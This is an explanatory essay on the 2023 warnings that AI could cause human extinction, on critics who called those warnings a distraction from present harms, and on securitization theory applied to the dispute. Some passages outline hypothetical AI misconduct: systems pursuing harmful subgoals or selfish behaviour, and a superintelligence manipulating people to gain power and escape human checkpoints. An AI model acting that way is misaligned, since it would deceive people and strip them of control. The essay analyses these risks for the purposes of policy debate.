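# The 2023 claim that AI extinction warnings distract from present harms, and how governments responded

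## The 2023 warnings about AI and human extinction

In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, prominent artificial intelligence researchers and the heads of leading AI companies publicly warned that the technology could wipe out humanity, and that preventing this should be a global priority. AI ethics researchers, the journal *Nature*, unions and rights groups immediately responded with the distraction critique, the argument that the extinction warning drew attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance, exploited labour and disinformation. They often added that the warning suited the AI industry. Some governments treated the warning as a priority. Others accepted it but ranked other harms beside or above it, and some dismissed it or left it out of their plans.

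The warning reached the public mainly through two texts, a long open letter in March and a single sentence in May.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's other proposals were fairly ordinary regulation: new authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm,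 and public funding for safety research. The institute added in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the halt would not affect products already on the market or most AI research.

The letter lists propaganda and job losses alongside "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilization. The letter itself does not contain the word "extinction", so it counts only partly as an extinction warning.

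The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, Fortune (2023) reported. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. Reuters first called it the primary donor in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, then issued a correction. More than 1,100 people signed within a week of the letter's date, including Musk, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, and two of the field's best-known scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to Daily Nous in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The institute later counted more than 31,000 signatures. No pause followed, and six months after the letter Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, whose executives he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

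### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they put that risk in the same class as nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies.

The statement's force came from its signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. It also listed the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Goudarzi (2023), writing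 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350. Bengio and Russell had signed both texts.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* brief. In a preamble, the organizers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge here means that each expert knows the others are worried, and knows that everyone else knows it too, which makes it easier to speak up.

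The signatories did not say how AI might kill people. Shortly before, the Center had circulated an explanation drawn from Bengio, which *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) summarized. Bengio worried most that a malevolent person might give a capable system a destructive instruction. A system might also misread a badly specified goal, or adopt a subgoal that helps it reach its target but does too much harm. In the longer term, Bengio thought, competition among AI systems could favour selfish behaviour, much as natural selection does among animals.

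Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose focus areas included potential risks from advanced AI, provided at least some of the Center's money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records that it recommended $5,160,000 for the Center in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended another $4,025,729 in April 2023, the month before the statement. Both grants were for general support, so neither shows that the funder commissioned the statement.

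The press release also discussed present harms, in a passage that readers of the later dispute tend to miss. The Center called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already feeling, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks. He argued that industry and governments should confront the risk to human existence as well. The sentence people signed did not include this passage, and that sentence circulated more widely than the rest of the release.

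### Existential risk and the two research camps

Both texts draw on the idea of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought into academic writing in the early 2000s. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, quote his 2013 definition, which covers hazards that threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The May signatories spoke only of extinction, but the second part of this definition is broader. A permanent tyranny might qualify even if everyone survived. A war that killed hundreds of millions might not qualify if civilization recovered.

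In 2023, people in the field commonly spoke of two camps. "AI ethics" researchers studied systems already in use, including whom a face-recognition tool misidentifies, who labels the training data and for what pay, and whose speech a filter removes. "AI safety" researchers asked whether people could keep control of systems far more capable than those of the time. The split predated the warnings. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper on the near-term and long-term camps in AI policy, argued for an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) complained that discussions of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, rarely if ever considered how existing systems could pose existential threats. They described ways existing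 systems might worsen dangers that researchers had already identified.

Their paper is a small piece of evidence that the camps overlapped. Bucknall worked on it as an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and the two published it at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The pause letter's notes cite it, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Being cited did not mean endorsing the letter, and Reuters found four experts who were unhappy to see their work used this way. But Seth Lazar, a philosopher who ran a laboratory on machine intelligence and normative theory, did sign it. The two labels are useful for describing a person's main worry, but not for sorting people into separate groups.

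### The warning as a securitizing move

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, gives political scientists a vocabulary for what the signatories were doing. It treats security as something people bring about by speaking. A textbook introduction from E-International Relations quotes Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde comparing this to betting, making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. In a "securitizing move", someone with standing presents a danger as a threat to survival. The move can fail, but if the right people accept it, the matter leaves ordinary politics and measures that would normally be out of the question become permissible.

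Securitization theory does not address whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal of danger persuaded people. Likewise, calling the May statement a securitizing move is not evidence that its signatories exaggerated.

A complete move has five parts. The two texts of 2023 supply them very unevenly.

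| Part of the move | Pause letter, March 2023 | One-sentence statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker: who raises the alarm | The signatories | The signatories |
| Threat: the danger to survival | Ever more powerful AI, built in an "out-of-control race" | "Extinction from AI", with no account of how |
| Referent object: what needs protecting | Society, civilization and humanity | Humanity, by implication |
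| Audience: whose acceptance the move needs | AI labs, and governments if the labs fail to act | Unstated |
| Exceptional measure: what the threat justifies | A six-month halt, or a government moratorium | Unstated, beyond "global priority" |

Even the referent object in the right-hand column has to be inferred, since the sentence has no word for "human". The audience has to be inferred from the context. Hendrycks told ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", while the press release addressed industry and governments. DW noted that the release also coincided with a meeting of American and European officials in Sweden, where AI regulation was on the agenda. Scholars disagree about who the audience for such a move is, and the critics' place in it is even harder to determine.

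The most important omission from the one-sentence May statement was a specific measure. A pause would have required a definite sacrifice from the leading companies, but their chief executives could sign the statement without committing to any particular act. It probably had to be that vague to get their signatures. It also left each government free to choose its own measures, or to endorse the warning and do nothing.

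Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells nonetheless class the May statement as a full-strength case of securitization. They analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and sorted them by whether their logic was threat-based or risk-based. In threat-based securitization, a speaker describes direct harm to something valued to justify exceptional measures. In risk-based securitization, a speaker points to conditions that could lead to harm, and the natural response is precaution and better management. They classed the May statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction, calls for urgent action and lists AI alongside nuclear war. They classed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based, although these also mentioned possible existential risks to humanity.

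That reading relies heavily on the nuclear comparison. The signatories wrote of "mitigating" a "risk", which is the language of management, and they also listed pandemics, which governments handle much of the time through ordinary health budgets. It seems safer to call the statement half a securitizing move, because the signatories described a threat of the largest possible size but proposed no exceptional measure.

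### When the thing to protect is humanity

Most securitizing moves concern threats to a state or a nation. The May signatories described a threat to humanity as a whole, which can be called a humanity-level frame. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) call securitization on a scale above the state "macrosecuritization". Smaller security concerns are then understood as parts of one very large threat. In the Cold War, the familiar example, governments across the world treated local conflicts as parts of a single global struggle.

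Buzan and Wæver also explained why the theory had paid so little attention to threats on that scale. States and similar groups find it easy to present one another as threats. It is harder to find an audience for a threat to everybody because, unlike most nations, humanity has no parliament, army or rival.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied this difficulty in a doctoral dissertation defended in October 2022 and often cited as Sears 2023. He asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole species. No world authority can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two competing arguments. One is that humanity is in danger and the powers must restrain themselves together. The other is that a rival endangers the nation, which must therefore stay ahead. When the second argument prevails, macrosecuritization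 fails, because leaders fear the other power more than the common threat. Sears thought three things determined which argument prevailed: how stable the distribution of power was, how much influence each argument's domestic advocates had over the state, and what political leaders personally believed about the threat.

Sears's main cases were the attempt at international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The atomic case shows the mechanism most clearly. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but the United States and the Soviet Union each came to see falling behind the other as the greater danger, and both built arsenals. Sears died in a fire in Montreal on 16 March 2023, six days before the pause letter appeared, so he never applied his thesis to that year's warnings.

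Sears's argument has weak points. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a colleague in the study of existential risk, Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, given that the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. The argument is also somewhat circular. Sears defined failure partly by the lack of a sufficient response from states, which makes it hard to find a case where the frame failed and humanity was protected anyway. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how that could happen. A government worried only about its own security might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or to guard their models against theft by a rival, and this would make everyone else safer too. In their account, how states describe the danger and what they do about it matter more than whether they name the nation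 or humanity as the thing to protect.

Securitization theory has another limit when used to compare governments. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, also treats talk of existential risk as a securitizing move. It argues that the theory can explain how AI reached the security agenda, but explains much less of what different systems of government then do about it.

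Hobson and Corry questioned the use of the word "humanity". They argued that those who have spoken in its name have often left people out, and that describing humanity as a single endangered species hides how unequally people produce and suffer from extreme risks. They feared that security for humanity would in practice mean decisions made by a small global elite within existing hierarchies. Sears had shared this concern. Belfield recalls an exchange in September 2020 in which Sears admitted that his own work had glossed over differences for the sake of "creating humanity", and asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?"

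## What the critics said and who they were

The first organized reply to the pause letter came from people whose work it had cited. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a statement through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after Google fired her in December 2020. Emily Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Margaret Mitchell had overseen ethical AI research at Google and now worked for Hugging Face, an AI company. "Stochastic Parrots", the paper in the letter's first footnote, lists these three and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major as its authors.

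The four critics agreed with some of the letter's proposals, and had suggested watermarks for synthetic media in 2021. They objected to how the letter described AI. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the software can do and makes it sound like a person, so people trust its output too readily and blame the machine for harms that are its builders' responsibility. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wrote that three harms were already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gathering power.

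These critics wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, publish their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They also wanted migrants, content moderators, artists and gig workers to have a say. They trusted academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley no more than they trusted its executives.

The critics went too far in one accusation, that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories had raised propaganda and lost jobs and had asked for liability. When Fox Business put the criticism to the Future of Life Institute for *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the institute pointed to its FAQ page, where it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage, among other harms. But that page was not part of the letter people had signed. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring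 active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

### The replies of May and June 2023

In early May Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning about digital intelligence. In a CNN interview he said that Gebru's concerns were less "existential" than his. Sixteen women and non-binary people answered him on 8 May in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). Many worked outside the United States and Britain, including Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, Joana Varon of Coding Rights in Brazil, and Paola Ricaurte of Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey. Gebru also signed, and Free Press is an American group, so the letter was hardly independent of the American critics.

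The signatories refused to let "wealthy white men" decide what counts as an existential threat. They wrote that the risk is already existential for a refugee who loses the right to asylum because of racism in border management. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult a wider range of experts, and above all the communities that technology harms most. In securitization terms, they were disputing the referent object, the thing under threat, by replacing Hinton's concern for the species with concern for particular people. This stretches the word "existential" a good deal. A person shut out of banking by a biased system suffers a serious injury, but nothing like what Bostrom defined. Their complaint about whose fears get a hearing is still valid without this broader use of the word.

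*No need to wait for the future*, a comment by Mittelstadt and Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute dated 15 May, dismissed the warnings more flatly than any other critics did, calling them "sci-fi" that was "dressed up as science". They wrote that AI was not on a path to surpassing human intelligence, and they doubted that such machines were even possible. Their forecast about AI's path has probably held up worse than anything else the critics wrote that spring. They argued that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverted attention from real dangers, such as recruitment software that might favour men because it had learned that most computer experts are men, and plausible but wrong ChatGPT answers that the programmers' site Stack Overflow had to ban. They also cited an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day. They proposed no particular law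 and did not claim that anyone profited from the warnings.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave the one-sentence statement a much more careful answer in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May, the same day as the statement. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard ran the research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan studied AI's effects on society. They conceded that the year's advances might have made a rogue AI more likely.

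Lazar and colleagues argued that a "global priority" has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut their data centres and hand everything to national governments. Most signatories presumably thought the danger was further off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, the critics reasoned, the harms of existing systems should come first, because people can act on those now. They also thought that a malicious or careless person using AI could do any given kind of damage long before an autonomous system could.

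This leaves out the possibility that a danger ten years away is urgent today because the precautions take ten years to build. An executive who expects rivals to carry on may also see little use in closing down alone. Lazar and colleagues partly allowed for the first point, since they wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and be ready for new ones. They also wanted the public to decide, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere favoured creating such systems.

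Rights advocates discussed the subject at RightsCon, a large digital rights conference held in Costa Rica in June. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, a newsletter for MIT Technology Review, described how the discussion there differed from the warnings in the news. Gebru told the conference that treating a tool as an agent was a mistake and "a diversion tactic", and that the people doing it had "poured billions of dollars into these companies". The remark about money fits Musk much better than Bengio, a university professor. Frederike Kaltheuner, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on technology, asked "Whose extinction?" She found the concern for humanity's future a bit cynical when marginalized people were already suffering harm. She wanted to start from known risks, and was particularly worried about companies offering chatbots as therapists.

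The same month, Amnesty International, in *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023), saw "a brutal double irony" in the May statement because its signatories had built the technology they were warning about and their companies had the power to keep it from doing harm. Amnesty pointed them to human rights due diligence, in which companies identify and prevent harm they may do to people's rights.

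Board members of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, were politer in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* (2023), published in The Conversation on 21 June. They had worked in AI for decades and said it was not their place to tell people not to worry about "the more exotic risks". They wanted to put those risks in proportion while governments were considering regulation with input from technology companies. They compared the remote possibility of an uncontrolled superintelligence with the 3.6 billion people highly vulnerable to climate change and the roughly one billion living on less than a dollar a day. This argument goes further than they needed, since the same figures would also make biased algorithms and invented chatbot answers lower priorities.

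In late June, the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for control of it, and that this helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also objected that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation while other communities were left out. Amba Kak, who directed the AI Now Institute in New York, told them that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

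### Five separate claims

These texts contain five claims, though they often read as one accusation. Any of the five could be true even if the others were false. In the table, "implied" marks a claim that the writers or speakers suggested but did not explicitly make.

| Text (2023) | The danger is speculative | The warning takes attention from present harms | It benefits AI companies | It lets a narrow group dominate | It feeds competition between nations |
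|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues, 31 March | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | No |
| Free Press letter, 8 May | Implied | Implied | No | Yes | No |
| Mittelstadt and Wachter, 15 May | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lazar and colleagues, 30 May | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gebru and Kaltheuner in Ryan-Mosley, June | Yes | Yes | Implied | No | No |
| ELLIS board in The Conversation, 21 June | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
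| *Nature* editorial, late June | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Critics who called the extinction risk speculative meant different things. Mittelstadt and Wachter thought the technology was not heading that way at all, while Lazar and colleagues thought the danger was some way off. The longest argument that extinction is improbable is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of three Montreal academics and a Google vice president. They identified three ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and altering the environment. They argued that AI could do none of these alone. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive, at least until machines ran the entire economy from mining to chip-making. People would also have to give it control of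 weapons. They called each of these steps a "checkpoint" at which humans could notice the danger and intervene.

The checkpoints only work if people stay free to use them. Richards and colleagues considered the possibility that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building its power plants or deploying its weapons. They proposed AI literacy and software like the tools that catch phishing emails as defences. These seem weak against a system they had assumed, for the sake of argument, to be better than people at almost every cognitive task. A machine that needs human labour also has a reason to keep humans alive, but that doesn't give it a reason to leave them in charge. A permanent loss of control would still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

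Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied directly to *Nature*'s editors in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was its current director, so both had a professional stake in the answer. They used commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough ceiling on acceptable risk. Applied once to eight billion people, that probability gives 800 expected deaths. The comparison is loose, because flights are repeated daily and extinction happens once, but their main point does not depend on it. They argued that several of the field's leading scientists had raised the alarm, and that the journal had assembled no comparable body of expertise to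 justify calling it fearmongering.

Richards and colleagues objected that reasoning of this kind resembles Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite loss, however tiny, outweighs everything else. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so an infinite loss stays infinite at any probability above zero. Taken seriously, they wrote, this would justify outlawing the chips that AI runs on and bombing data centres. But Price and Connelly's argument did not depend on an infinite loss. They were counting people alive now, and for a finite number of lives the probability matters a great deal.

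**Attention.** Every text in the table says or hints that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, which is the core of the distraction critique. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made the point most sharply. *Attention on existential risk from AI* quotes her as calling the extinction story a "ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention". Richards and colleagues explained the diversion by noting that legislatures pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention tends to settle on one issue. Even a law against rogue AI might do damage if, for instance, a limit on publishing AI models openly got in the way of rules meant to make the systems transparent or prevent monopolies.

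Whether attention actually moved is an empirical question, but whether moving it would have been wrong depends on how large the danger is. *Attention on existential risk from AI* argues that if people agreed about the risks, they would have little left to dispute about distraction. The critics' second claim therefore depends on their first more than most of them acknowledged.

The critics agreed that AI companies benefited from the extinction warnings but disagreed about how. *Nature*'s editors thought the warnings weakened the case for regulating the companies. Lazar and colleagues thought company leaders were using the warnings to ask for regulation that would "further cement their power". Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, described something between the two in The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. She said industry figures talked about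 hypothetical future systems to "position accountability right out into the future". She feared that the licences they favoured would become a box-ticking exercise, with no real liability when systems went wrong. A government's response could hardly confirm all three accounts, because the same warning would have to lead to too little regulation in the first and too much of the wrong kind in the second.

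The ELLIS board and the Free Press signatories both objected that too narrow a group was being heard. The board wanted the views of the wider research community included, while the signatories spoke for refugees, religious minorities and others on whom governments and companies use the technology. A panel with more computer scientists would have satisfied the board but not the signatories. That October, unions and civil-society groups made a complaint much like the signatories' about the British government's AI summit.

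Among the texts in the table, only the *Nature* editorial claims that extinction warnings can fuel competition between nations. Sears treated the threat to humanity and the threat from a rival nation as competing for leaders' belief. The editors suggested that the first can strengthen the second, because a government that hears about an all-powerful machine may decide to own it. If the editors were right, presenting AI as a threat to all humanity could fail because leaders believed it.

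### More regulation, from insiders

Most of the critics favored regulation. Gebru and colleagues wanted compulsory disclosure and liability, the ELLIS board explicitly asked for regulation, and West complained that licensing would be too weak. Lazar and colleagues called for the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Richards and colleagues were more hesitant, wanting action on surveillance and disinformation but doubting that governments should control advanced AI research the way they control nuclear research.

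The pause letter also includes several of these measures, such as watermarks and liability for harm. The two sides disagreed more about reasons than about laws, and the critics would probably have supported much of the letter if its first paragraph had been different. But they did disagree about the halt itself and about who would supervise the companies.

The critics worked in the field themselves. Gebru and Mitchell had both worked at Google, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president there when the Noema essay appeared. The ELLIS board members build machine-learning systems for a living. The dispute is therefore hard to explain as one between people who understand the technology and people who don't. Agüera y Arcas's position at Google also complicates the charge that talk of extinction serves the industry, since he co-wrote one of the fullest arguments against making extinction a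 priority.

### The critics in 2025 and 2026

The most developed recent statement comes from the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, including risks from highly powerful systems. But they reject artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-like ability across most tasks, as the sole focus of policy.

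Loi and colleagues find three faults in arguments about AI extinction risk. Forecasters treat AGI as something that will arrive, when societies could still choose whether to build it. Risk estimates look scientific but are only opinions expressed as numbers, because they rest on polls of experts about an event with no precedent. Calculations that multiply a small probability by a vast number of future people leave out dignity and rights, which nobody can count in the same way. Loi and colleagues also describe a different route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI and gets far less attention, though they admit that showing a bias in attention would take empirical research.

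Much of this criticism works better against longtermism than against the extinction warning, since the 2023 signatories could fear the death of everyone now alive without caring about trillions of future people. The objection to treating AGI as destiny is stronger, because it applies to company heads who warn about a technology while promising to deliver it. Loi and colleagues also offer practical alternatives: methods for assessing an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, tests of whether chatbots mislead voters in German and Swiss elections, and investigations of data centres and of the workers who train AI.

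Gebru has moved further towards building an alternative. In *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026), an interview that AI Now and two partner organizations published before the February 2026 AI summit in India, she attacks the attempt to create a "machine god", one giant model for every purpose. She argues that such a model is "never going to be safe" because nobody has defined its task. Her example is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, which doctors have used to transcribe notes on patients. It has inserted invented text, whereas older speech software made mistakes but did not make up whole passages.

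Gebru would rather see small organizations build single-purpose tools and share their resources. Te Hiku Media does this for the Māori language in New Zealand, Lesan does it for Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP does it for Ghanaian languages. DAIR is building its own computing cluster for a one-time cost of $400,000 instead of using cloud services, which it calculates would cost almost $2 million a year. Gebru does not discuss extinction in the interview, but her engineering argument is close to that of the people she criticized in 2023, who also doubt that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a system that accepts any input and can produce any output.

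Bender has not softened her position. She and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which Scientific American printed in February 2024. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to divert regulators from wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography to imaginary scenarios. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna discussed a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had held with Max Tegmark and others. Sanders, a long-standing ally of organized labour, had mentioned data centres and workers but spent most of his time on the loss of human control, which Hanna found "really disappointing".

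One panellist, David Krueger, had said that the danger lay more in autonomous agents than in chatbots. Bender answered that an agent is a machine for producing synthetic text that someone has connected to other software, so that it takes random actions in the world. Hanna added that Krueger's account shifted responsibility away from the people who decide to connect it. She has a point about responsibility, but Bender's description, if accurate, is a reason to fear such systems whether or not they think or understand.

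The dispute returned to the news in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026) repeated the 2023 critique almost unchanged in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, written for The Intercept. She would not guess whether the executives were sincere, but argued that talk of extinction was convenient for them either way. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

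A week later, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accepted in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, an article for the Indian news site Newslaundry, that the executives' reasons might be self-serving, but warned that dismissing the danger "can be catastrophic".

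## Whether the critics count as an audience that said no

In securitization theory, a move succeeds only if its audience accepts it. The critics who called the extinction warning a distraction count as an audience that said no only if the warning was a securitizing move, they belonged to the audience whose acceptance it needed, and they withheld that acceptance. The claim that they belonged to that audience is the weakest of the three. If it is false, the critics could not have defeated the warning simply by rejecting it, and any influence they had on governments must have come through persuading someone else.

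### The warning as a request

The signatories of 2023 tried to have AI treated as a threat to survival, even though those who signed the May statement proposed no exceptional measure. Securitization scholars mostly study governments, which can declare a threat and then act on it, but Hinton and Bengio had no emergency powers. Floyd (2020), in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, calls people in their position "securitisation requesters", who describe a threat so that someone more powerful will act on it. Arms manufacturers do this, sometimes just to sell weapons, and so do environmental groups that want states to sign strict climate agreements. A requester needs enough social standing to get an issue onto the agenda, and the May signatories had it.

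The company heads fit this category awkwardly because they were also what Floyd calls the "threatener", the agent at the source of the danger, whom a securitizing speaker would normally warn to stop. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could have carried out part of their own request.

If the warning was a request, its success depended on the labs and governments that could carry it out. Hardly any of the critics held a position in either, so describing the warning as a request, which is more accurate, makes it harder to count them as its audience.

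### Who has to be convinced

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made the audience decisive in their 1998 book but said very little about it. They wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Acceptance did not have to come from free discussion, because in their view any order rests on coercion as well as consent. Wæver later defined the audience as those who have to be convinced for the move to succeed, and added that this varies with the political system and the issue. That definition doesn't settle whether the critics count as an audience, because we can't tell whether they had to be convinced without already knowing whether the warning could succeed without them.

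Thierry Balzacq's distinction between moral and formal support is more useful. As Wertman and Kaunert explain in *The Audience in Securitization Theory* (2022), a government going to war wants the public's moral support, but it needs formal support from the institution that can legally authorize it. Roe's *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008) applied this distinction to Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The public could help establish that Iraq was a security matter, but Parliament's support for the extraordinary measures was more crucial. Roe therefore divided securitization into a "stage of identification", when people come to see something as a threat, and a "stage of mobilization", when they back the measures against it.

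The critics could not give formal support, since no law on AI needs the approval of Gebru's institute or of *Nature*. But at the stage of identification, they could offer the agreement of researchers known for studying what AI does to people. The organizers of the May statement evidently cared about such agreement. They said they wanted to create common knowledge among experts, so other experts were at least one of the groups they were addressing.

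Léonard and Kaunert's *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* (2010), which Wertman and Kaunert summarize, divides the audience further, into three "streams". The "problem" stream consists of fellow decision-makers. The "policy" stream consists of specialists and technocrats, who respond to arguments from knowledge and efficiency. The "politics" stream includes the general public, pressure groups and election results. Their example was a 2003 British proposal to process asylum seekers in centres outside the European Union, which failed because the government persuaded none of the three.

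In this model, Gebru and Lazar look like specialists in the policy stream, and Amnesty looks like a pressure group in the politics stream. But the specialists in the asylum case worked on asylum within British government circles and would have had to design the scheme, so losing them did a minister much more harm than ignoring an open letter from a research institute abroad.

Mark Salter's model has four settings, which he called elite, technocratic, scientific and popular, and his case study shows how unequal their influence can be. Total Information Awareness was an American surveillance programme that collapsed in 2003. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee that Salter treated as the scientific audience all backed it, but the Senate's rejection was enough to end it. Since the scientists' approval could not save the programme, the case gives no reason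 to think their disapproval could have stopped it.

Wertman and Kaunert complain that all these models list audiences without explaining why one group's support is essential and another's is not. They argue that an audience matters either because the law gives it a say or because the people involved believe they need its support. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American protection, and he obtained a fatwa from the religious establishment before half a million American soldiers entered the country. Similarly, the AI critics would count as a political audience only if some government had behaved as though it could not go ahead without them, and inviting a few of them to a meeting falls well short of that.

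Côté (2016), in *Agents without agency*, compared securitization theory with 32 empirical studies and found that real audiences are much more active than the theory implies. They argue back and help shape what counts as a threat. This describes the critics very well, but they do not meet Côté's definition of an audience, which requires the ability to authorize the speaker's view of the issue and legitimize the security measures that follow.

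### Objecting on behalf of others

Floyd is more radical. In an earlier article, *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, she rejected the idea that an audience has to approve a securitization. In the 2020 article she returns to the ordinary meaning of "audience", which is whoever the speaker is addressing. A securitizing speaker warns the threatener and promises protection to the referent object, so those two are the audience. Other people who object do so on someone else's behalf, and Floyd calls them "functional actors".

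This works less well when the referent object is humanity. Everyone then belongs to the audience, including the signatories, the critics and every member of parliament, so the term no longer distinguishes one group from another. Still, the distinction between objecting for oneself and objecting for others is relevant to the 2023 texts, because the critics wrote mostly about refugees, content moderators and people whom software misidentifies, and seldom about dangers to themselves.

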